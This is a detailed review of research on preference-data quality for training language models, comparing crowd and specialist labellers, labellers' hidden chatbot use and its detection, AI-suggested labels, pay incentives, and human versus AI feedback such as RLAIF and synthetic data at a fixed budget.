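Results can be far worse when workers are less carefully selected. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had lightly screened Mechanical Turk workers judge whether a text was consistent with its source and explain each answer. They read the submissions, rejected many poor ones and had other people redo them. Even then, workers agreed only 60.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07, barely better than chance. Workers who labelled more examples did better, but most stopped after a few.

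Two of the researchers acted as experts on the disputed examples. They discussed each case on which they disagreed, and agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%. Most of the changes went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one of them had found a problem that the other had missed. In a vote, that discovery would have counted as one opinion among several. For technical answers, letting labellers show each other the errors they find may therefore help more than adding voters.

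Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, 165 crowd workers and its three authors, all doctoral students. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with them substantially less. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the crowd's disagreement, which was concentrated on texts that also divided the students and the models. When the researchers clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement rose among both people and capable models, which suggests that Anthropic's light instructions may have reduced agreement too.

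### Attentive workers still miss confident errors

Removing careless workers still leaves the errors that careful workers overlook. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. The models summarised news, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

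| Tone of answer | Crowd found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd found fewer. The crowd found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer mistakes. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't a perfectly neutral standard, but the gap between the two groups is very large.

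These workers were paying attention. In an earlier round of the study, the researchers included answers to the wrong question, and workers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. The instructions also told workers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error and rate the quality of each. Many of the missed errors may therefore reflect a lack of time more than a lack of knowledge, and a busy specialist paid by the label could miss them too.

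Having workers look for specific errors before giving an overall score is a partial remedy. Their scores reflected the errors more closely than those of people who gave only a score. This takes extra time, and it can't help with errors that the workers never find.

### Where ordinary preference is the point

Many requests don't require labellers to find hidden errors. If someone wants a friendlier version of an email, the main thing to measure is whether ordinary readers like it. Bai and colleagues chose open conversation because people have complex intuitions about it that are easy to collect but hard to turn into rules. They expected other methods to be better for honesty, since many facts don't depend on human judgement. The quality of technical answers also depends partly on ordinary preference. For example, a beginner may be a better judge than a professor of whether an explanation of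 recursion is easy to follow.

A crowd can also reflect a wider range of users than a panel of specialists, though neither project did this especially well. A few dozen people in the United States supplied much of the HH-RLHF data. Of the 270 OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. A small number of volunteers also produced a large share of the OpenAssistant messages, so the data reflects their tastes more than other contributors'.

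*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should recruit labellers who reflect the people a model is meant to serve, and publish each person's labels rather than only the merged result. It also cites an analysis showing that the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much these developers still rely on crowds.

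Newer public datasets have tighter quality control than HH-RLHF had. In the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of training-phase tasks were attention tests. A batch of work could enter the main phase only if labellers passed at least 85% of its tests. In the main phase, labellers had to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and the project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks. These controls are sensible for a dataset about how people's preferences differ, but they would help much less with code, because Hosking's workers were attentive and still missed most factual errors, and Wu's experiment showed that people will justify a choice they never made.

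Another option is to skip recruitment and ask a chatbot's own users which of two answers they prefer. Some users click without reading, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates each user's attentiveness with a statistical method from the same family as Dawid–Skene and filters the data accordingly. This filtering improved the trained models in its experiments. Users may judge answers to some technical questions better than any crowd worker, because they can run the code on their own project and see whether it works. Someone who asks about a drug interaction usually can't test the answer, and is asking because they don't know it.

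## Labellers who use AI: the Mechanical Turk study

A labeller who can't judge a technical answer, or doesn't want to spend the time, can ask a chatbot. The developer then unknowingly pays human wages for AI feedback. HelpSteer3's vendors tried to enforce a ban on AI tools, whereas *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project that allowed such tools under strict guidelines.

Copied labels also weaken the usual checks. If 40% of labellers copy the same model and three people label each pair, at least two of the three labels will come from the model on 35% of pairs, and its answer will become the majority label. Because copiers agree with one another, they also raise measured agreement, and a method like Dawid–Skene may rate them among the most reliable workers.

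### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated how common AI use was among crowd workers about six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract from about 400 words to about 100, or $15 an hour at an estimated four minutes per summary. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers. The task came from a 2019 study, so they also had summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

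GPTZero, a commercial detector, had recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers trained their own classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a chatbot wrote a text. Its training data consisted of 128 of the older summaries, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries from ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back for testing, and 97% when the test used abstracts left out of training.

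The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a probability above 50%, and 15 of them (33%) a probability above 98%. The published estimate that 33–46% of workers used a language model is therefore a range because it covers both cut-offs. The small sample creates more uncertainty than the choice of cut-off does, as the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

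The web page also recorded every key press and paste, which gave the researchers a separate check on the classifier. Workers had typed five summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. They had pasted something into the other 41, but many workers pasted phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared very little text with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of those as chatbot-written, as one would expect if workers had pasted in a chatbot's answer. Still, five typed summaries are a small sample for checking for false alarms, and a worker could retype a chatbot's answer.

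### From writing summaries to choosing answers

Summaries are especially tempting to hand over to a chatbot, which can write one in seconds when a person would need minutes. A chatbot wouldn't save a careless labeller any time in choosing between two answers, because the labeller can click on one faster than the chatbot could read them. Veselovsky and colleagues limit their warning to tasks that produce text.

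Labellers may be as tempted to use AI for comparing technical answers as for writing summaries, even though comparing only requires a click. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, as assumed earlier, pasting both answers into a chatbot saves nearly all of that time. Many projects also ask labellers to explain their choice in writing.

The problem also occurs in specialist projects. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers hired experts through an annotation service to choose the better of two AI-written research plans. They caught one labeller using a language model during the pilot. They then banned such tools and added instructions to the guidelines in white text, which a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would receive if a labeller pasted in the whole document. This single case doesn't show how common the practice is among experts.

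### What prevention achieved

A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), moved the task to Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. About a third of 168 workers there appeared to use a language model. The researchers then divided 720 more workers into nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of request and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group.

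| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate by a little over 40%. Asking people to use their own words made little difference by itself. Each figure has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

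Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. Thirty-one workers had finished implausibly fast or left traces of ChatGPT's website in their text, and only 11 of them admitted using it. Disabling pasting to prevent AI use can make any remaining use harder to detect, because it removes one of the best signs of copying.

A ban may even lower quality. The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others, although they also resembled one another more. Directly asking workers not to use AI reduced the share of key terms even among summaries judged human. Those workers may have submitted poorer summaries, or the classifier may have missed some good AI-written ones in the other groups. If a model judges technical answers better than the labellers do, a successful ban will make the labels worse. But the developer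 could then buy labels directly from the model for much less.

### Newer evidence on prevalence

The choice of platform now seems to matter more than any of these measures. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed five groups of about 50 people on drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Mainly using records of typing and pasting, they detected AI use in the written answers of fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, although workers on both platforms had approval ratings above 98%.

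On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected no AI use in the group they had asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copying and pasting reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the data. They had no confirmed cases against which to test their signs of AI use, though this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between the platforms. Comparing their results with the 2023 figures can't show a trend, because answering a survey differs too much from summarising an abstract.

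Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen AI use in their data. They usually noticed it from the writing style or from work that arrived too quickly. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept some without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

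### Detecting copied labels without known answers

When a labeller submits only a click, there is no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look instead for agreement between workers that a model's labels can't explain. For pairs with two possible labels, their method works like this:

1. Have a language model label the same pairs, or a sample of them.
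2. Group the pairs by the model's label, so that one group contains all the pairs on which it chose A.
3. Take a pair that the worker labelled, and find a colleague who labelled it too. Add a point if their labels match.
4. Take a different pair from the same group that the colleague labelled. Subtract a point if the colleague's label on this pair matches the worker's label from step 3.
5. Do this for all the worker's pairs and average the results, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the data.

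Suppose that on the pairs where the model chose A, honest workers choose A 60% of the time and agree with one another 75% of the time. Their labels on two unrelated pairs from this group would match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so an honest worker averages 0.75 − 0.52 = 0.23 points. A worker who copies the model always answers A, which matches an honest worker's label 60% of the time on both the same pair and different pairs, so the copier averages zero. Two copiers always match each other in both cases, so they also average zero.

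Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers that people on Prolific had labelled. They replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. When comparing a randomly chosen real labeller with a randomly chosen cheat, the method scored the real labeller higher about 85% of the time. The figure was 70% for the best alternative and 68% for Dawid–Skene. Some of the real labellers may also have been cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is.

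The method works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheats, since a different model's labels explain less of the agreement between cheats. It can also miss someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's. A bigger problem for technical work is that the method relies on people knowing something the model doesn't. If a strong model and a group of careful programmers all identify the working program every time, the programmers also score zero.

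### When the platform supplies the suggestion

Some developers openly show labellers an AI suggestion and ask them to correct it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this saved time and money, but a newer experiment showed no sign of a time saving. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. In the main part of the experiment, which used conversations about vaccination and COVID-19, workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama. Some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

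GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels a great deal. The majority chose 81–87% of the suggested themes among workers who had seen them, but only 40% among workers who hadn't. Workers with suggestions also felt more confident, although they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and superfluous themes. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions. Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. But a developer who used the assisted labels as gold labels, meaning human-checked labels treated as true, would greatly overestimate GPT-4's performance.

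Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 people on Prolific tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the figure was right. They had planted the errors themselves, so they knew the correct answers.

| Error in the suggestion | Share of errors that people caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
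| Figure that broke the task's rules on what counts | 31% |

Participants were good at comparing numbers but missed most of the errors that required them to understand the rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. Catching errors in technical answers often requires the same kind of understanding. Participants could also be too suspicious, and on one table only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong. Every participant saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many mistakes the same people would have made without them.

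Simple remedies did little. Neither a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have made people more wary, had a clear effect. Participants flagged slightly fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure for each one. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors. Telling labellers that suggestions may be wrong might not help much either, because in Wu's experiment with secretly swapped answers, even people who could describe the trick afterwards had missed most of the swaps.

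Earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that when people correct automatic labels, the remaining errors are more systematic than those people make when working alone. This is worse for training a reward model, even if the total number of errors falls, because more data won't average out systematic errors.

Asking for the person's judgement first is safer. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), labellers compared two possible actions by an AI agent and submitted their preference with a written explanation. The interface then showed an AI analysis of the differences, and labellers could revise their answers. This helps them notice things they overlooked without influencing their first judgement, but it cannot save time.

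In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had two different models transcribe old French medical directories and showed people only the fields, such as a doctor's name or address, on which the models differed. Reviewers saw two conflicting versions, so they had no single suggestion to accept. The models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 fields, which left fewer than 15% for people to review. The approach suits preference pairs less well because they have only two possible labels, so two models that are both wrong always agree, whereas two wrong transcriptions will rarely be identical.

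### Why paying for accuracy gets more expensive

Even people who can catch the AI's errors need a reason to look for them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study a worker who sees an AI suggestion and decides how carefully to check it. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, this effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2, and if the suggestion is wrong, the worker catches the error with probability e. The submitted label is wrong only if the AI is wrong and the worker misses the error, so it is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − e).

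Suppose the developer pays R for each correct label. A risk-neutral worker, who cares only about average pay and not about how much it varies, maximises

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost of effort at the rate e. The worker does best when these rates are equal, at e = Rp, so the developer has to set R = 0.5/p to get an effort of 0.5.

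| AI error rate | Reward per correct label | Expected pay, accepting everything | Expected pay, effort 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2% | 25 | 24.50 | 24.75 |

In both rows, checking earns the worker an extra 0.25 and takes effort valued at 0.125. When the AI is nearly always right, almost all the money is for accuracy that the AI supplied. If full effort costs $8.75, the earlier estimate for one specialist's label, a reward of 25 is about $440 per correct label, and it raises accuracy from 98% to 99%.

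Yin and colleagues prove that this problem affects accuracy-based pay in general. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct labels, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under other accuracy-based rules, such as bonuses for high scores or rewards for agreeing with colleagues, the minimum expected pay for a risk-neutral worker grows in proportion to log(1/p), which is much slower but still without limit as p approaches zero.

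The proof assumes that pay can't be negative, so the developer can't fine people for errors. It also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate, and a developer who knows the AI's error rate can do much better. If the AI errs on 2% of a batch of 1,000 labels, a worker who accepts everything will submit about 20 errors, and one who makes an effort of 0.5 will submit about 10. By my calculation from the same model, a bonus of about 720 for submitting no more than 15 errors would sustain that effort for about 0.7 per label. But someone would have to know the correct label for all 1,000 pairs.

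### Planting errors for workers to find

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, so that the developer needs to know the correct labels for only a few items. Suppose the developer deliberately shows a wrong suggestion on a random 5% of items and pays a bonus of 10 each time the worker corrects one. The expected bonus per item is 0.05 × 10 × e, so expected pay rises by 0.5 per unit of effort. The worker again chooses an effort of 0.5, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The expected bonus is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item, compared with 24.75 when the developer paid for every correct label. On the dollar scale above, the worker earns $175 for each planted error caught, and the developer pays an average of about $4.40 per item, plus the cost of preparing the planted items.

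This depends on workers being unable to recognise planted items without checking them. If workers can partly tell them apart, and so think an ordinary item has a 4% chance of being planted instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always tell, they have no reason to check the ordinary items, whose labels the developer will use.

The most convincing planted items are the AI's own past mistakes that people have since corrected. A developer can make many more by altering correct suggestions, but these may stand out. With preference pairs, this means recommending the worse answer, which a labeller would notice at a glance if the pair is easy. Beck's participants caught most mistyped figures but few errors that broke the rules, so a bonus for finding easy errors could reward shallow checking that misses the hard ones.

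Workers could also earn the bonus by copying answers from another chatbot, which would spot many of the altered suggestions. Using the AI's past mistakes makes this harder, provided other models make the same mistakes.

The model also assumes that workers respond predictably to bonuses. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers, and it still did better than the alternatives when those workers responded a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as expected. Real people may respond less, as Beck's experiment suggests, although its bonus was small and went only to the top tenth. A trial with real labellers would also need correct labels for the planted items, which again requires specialists when the answers are technical.

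## Human and AI labels compared: RLAIF and a fixed-budget study

If labellers would ask a chatbot anyway, a developer can ask one directly. Anthropic did so in 2022 for judgements about harm. Google then compared human and AI labels on the same pairs, and a later study compared what a fixed budget buys from each source.

### Written principles instead of harm labels

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), introduced the method for generating AI feedback. Crowd workers had labelled which replies were more harmful for HH-RLHF. Anthropic replaced those labels with a language model's, and the only human guidance about harm was a short list of principles and a few worked examples.

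Anthropic started with a model it had trained only to be helpful. The model answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. Anthropic trained a second model to imitate the rewritten answers, and that model then produced two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. Another language model labelled each pair.

Anthropic gave the AI labeller a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic then rescaled the probabilities that the labeller assigned to (A) and (B) as its next words so that they added up to 1. The result is a soft label, such as "70% for A", whereas a hard label would just be "A".

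With a soft label q for answer A, the reward model's loss on a pair becomes

loss = −q × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

For a single pair, this loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is log(q/(1 − q)). A soft label of 70% therefore moves the gap towards 0.85, whereas with a hard label the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Anthropic got much better results with soft labels.

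Larger models picked the better answer more often when they reasoned first, but after writing that (A) was better, they gave (A) a probability of nearly 100%. Anthropic fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap between the two answers' scores to at most 0.41. Without the limit, the trained model's answers became more extreme.

Anthropic combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only part of the human work. Crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. But this doesn't show that the AI labelled more accurately, because the human labels reflected an older goal. The earlier workers had probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas the people judging the new models had instructions to prefer replies that explained the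 objection. AI feedback does have a practical advantage here, because a developer who changes the goal can relabel everything without hiring anyone.

Too much training on the AI labels made the model overly harsh with some users, and it told many others that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Changing some of the principles to warn against overreaction seemed to help.

### How Google's AI labeller worked

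A fair comparison needs human and AI labels for the same answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) used Google's PaLM 2, a leading model in 2023, to relabel pairs that people had already labelled. It used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that OpenAI had collected, and more than 40,000 pairs from each of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF.

For the summaries, the process worked like this:

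1. PaLM 2 received a Reddit post, two summaries and instructions that defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
2. It explained which summary was better.
3. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt, asked for the preferred summary, and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word.
4. They repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results to get a soft label.
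5. They trained a small reward model on the soft labels.
6. They used reinforcement learning to train a small version of PaLM 2 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Step 4 deals with position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, by averaging the results from both orders. If a labeller always gives the first answer 90%, answer A gets 90% in one order and 10% in the other, so the average is 50% and the label shows no preference. If A gets 90% in one order and 70% in the other, the average is 80% and the label still favours A. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%.

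Having the AI labeller reason before answering slightly raised its agreement with the human labels on summaries, from 76.1% to 77.5% with short instructions and from 77.4% to 78.0% with detailed ones. Showing it worked examples mostly lowered agreement on summaries and helpfulness, but raised it on harmlessness. Averaging the results of 16 randomly varied explanations also made the labels on summaries worse.

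The AI labeller agreed with the human labeller on 78% of summaries, slightly above the 73–77% agreement among OpenAI's human labellers. But Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human labeller had been confident, and these were presumably easier. The best agreement was 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

### What human evaluators preferred

People then judged the trained models' answers without using either set of labels. Three evaluators ranked the answers to each summarization or helpfulness prompt. For harmlessness, they marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful. The "starting model" in the table had no preference training.

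| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Neither result differs significantly from an even split, but its 12-point advantage in harmlessness is statistically significant.

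The length adjustment matters because both trained models wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the starting model's. Lee and colleagues estimated how the chance of winning depended on relative length, then calculated the win rate for answers of equal length. The adjustment removed about half of the improvement in summaries, but human and AI labels still performed similarly.

The reward models' accuracy makes this result more surprising. For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels matched held-out human labels 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels matched them 74.2% of the time. For helpfulness, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. But the same people produced the test labels and the human training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning their habits, including bad ones.

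Another experiment suggests that this accuracy is a poor guide. Lee and colleagues trained two summary reward models on AI labels, one on labels made with the short prompt and the other on labels made with detailed instructions and reasoning. The short-prompt model matched human labels more often, 77.9% of the time compared with 74.2%. But after reinforcement learning with each model, evaluators preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the detailed-prompt model 59% of the time.

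The AI labels were also cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated their cost at GPT-4's 2023 prices, although their own labeller was PaLM 2. Labelling a pair of summaries in both orders took two runs, each with 830 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 61 of output, and would have cost about $0.06. Google's human labelling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. The estimate excludes the cost of training labellers and the higher pay of experts.

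### A labeller no stronger than the model it trains

The AI labeller in these experiments was much larger than the model being trained, so Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller of the same size as the model for the summaries. Its labels matched the human ones 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large labeller. Evaluators still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large labeller was used. Adjusted for length, both figures were 59%.

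Averaging over both orders may be part of the reason. The small labeller often chose a response for its position, and averaging moves such labels towards 50%, where they have little effect on the reward model. Many of its other errors may have been random and so partly cancelled each other out.

Lee and colleagues also tested a version without a reward model, which they call direct RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the AI labeller rated each new answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each one. For example, probabilities of 20% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 30% for an 8 would produce a score of 7.1. They then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. This version avoids the problem of a reward model becoming unreliable as the answers change, but a language model has to rate every answer produced during training.

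Evaluators preferred the direct version's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, and its answers on the helpfulness task 66% of the time. For helpfulness, the labeller and the starting model were exactly the same model, so it improved by training on its own judgements. This can work when a model can identify good answers more reliably than it can write them, but it offers no obvious way to correct technical mistakes that the model can't detect.

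### Copying a stronger model's answers

Training on a stronger model's comparisons of answers may be an indirect way of learning from that model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many public projects trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then used GPT-4 to label preference pairs. Because the second stage used a better model, it might have helped even if preference training itself added nothing.

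"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compared two ways of training several open models on prompts from ShareGPT. The first fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. The second fine-tuned it on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The second method worked as well as the first or better for every model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first method's fine-tuning stage, its preference labels added little or nothing. Using Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

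The evaluation was likely to favour AI feedback, because the model that labelled the training pairs also judged the final answers, using the same prompt. The benefit of AI feedback depended heavily on the model being trained. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of about 70% whether the pairs contained its own answers or those of Llama 7B, a weaker model. Llama 7B stayed below 50% with either set.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible explanation with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The strong model's answers are typically better than about 80% of them, and the weak model's better than about 40%. If labels compare only the weak model's own answers, training has few excellent answers to reinforce, so the weak model improves but does not catch up with the strong one. Training the weak model to imitate the strong model works better.

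This objection may apply to part of Google's result, since the large PaLM 2 could have written summaries for the small one to imitate. But it doesn't apply to the improvement in helpfulness when a model judged its own answers, because there was no stronger model to copy. It also matters less to developers whose models are among the strongest, since they have few better answers to imitate.

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so their comparisons can teach a model things that their own answers don't. Having a language model compare two answers can cost more than having it write one, because it has to read both. A developer with access to a stronger model should therefore test training on that model's answers before paying for AI labels.

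### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same number of pairs, but a developer with a fixed budget can afford far more AI labels than human ones. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore gave both methods the same budget in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to give helpful answers or summarise posts.

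The human data for helpfulness came mainly from HelpSteer3's general subset, and the human data for summaries from the OpenAI collection that Google had used. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a random persona, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and produced two possible answers or summaries. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times with the order randomised, and the majority choice became the label.

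| | Price per pair | Pairs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, either task | $1.30 | 769 |
| Synthetic, helpfulness | $0.0102 | About 98,000 |
| Synthetic, summaries | $0.0194 | About 51,500 |

Human pairs cost about 127 times as much as synthetic ones for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summaries. This is close to the estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that AI labels are often 10 to 100 times cheaper than full human annotation. Google's ratio of human to AI labelling cost was about 11. About 99% of the cost of the synthetic pairs came from the 32 comparisons made for each one. By my calculation from the published totals, a single comparison per pair would have cut the cost of a helpfulness pair to about a twentieth of a cent.

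For each budget, Banerjee and colleagues first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers and then used DPO on the pairs. To measure a win rate, they had another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judge each new answer against a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts.

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate levelled off for two models and fell for Olmo, from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Over the same spending range, the share of Olmo's answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest tracking that share as an easily measured warning sign, though it didn't reliably detect every decline.

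HelpSteer3 made little difference up to $1,000, which bought only 769 pairs. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The study tested nothing between $1,000 and $13,000, so it can't show at what budget human data overtook synthetic data.

On summaries, human data never caught up. For Qwen, small amounts of it did harm:

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
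|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Unlike the other two models, Qwen could already summarise fairly well. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damaged this skill, and that improving it would have taken more data. A developer with a capable model and a small budget for specialists could face the same problem, though training less intensively might avoid it.

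### Preferences taken from Reddit votes

Human preferences can also be free. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, and the two comments in each pair answer the same question. The questions cover 18 areas, including engineering, physics, medicine and law, so SHP looks like a cheap source of technical preferences.

The main difficulty is that early comments collect more votes because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. If a comment posted at noon has 120 points and one posted at nine has 50, the noon comment counts as preferred. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, because the earlier comment might have scored higher only because more people saw it.

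The votes still aren't independent, because Reddit users can see the current score and a high score attracts more votes. Stanford also warns in its description of the dataset that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

In Banerjee's experiments, training on SHP left all three models below their untrained baselines. The researchers had filtered SHP to four subject areas and one pair per post, and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. Training on HH-RLHF gave better results than SHP but worse results than HelpSteer3, although the helpfulness test used HH-RLHF's own prompts.

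Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the votes, but Google's results suggest that the comments are a problem too. Lee and colleagues at Google had also tried SHP, and after they adjusted for length, neither the human nor the AI labels produced a meaningful improvement. If the votes were the only problem, replacing them with AI labels should have helped. Forum comments differ greatly from an assistant's answers in style and purpose, so a model trained to prefer the better comment may still learn to write like a forum user.

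### Combining the two sources

Human data was better for two models at the highest budget, and synthetic data was better when money was short, which is a reason to try mixing them. Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures costing $13,000 in total, with 95–99% of the money going to human data. Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper that even these mixtures contain many of them. For helpfulness, spending 90% on human data would still buy 14 synthetic pairs for every human pair, and the numbers are roughly equal only at 99%.

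On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. In the summary task, Llama reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data, but only 52–56% with any mixture. The mixture with the most synthetic data contained about 33,500 synthetic pairs, more than twice as many as Llama's best synthetic-only run used. The human pairs therefore probably made the result worse, although too much training on synthetic data may also have contributed.

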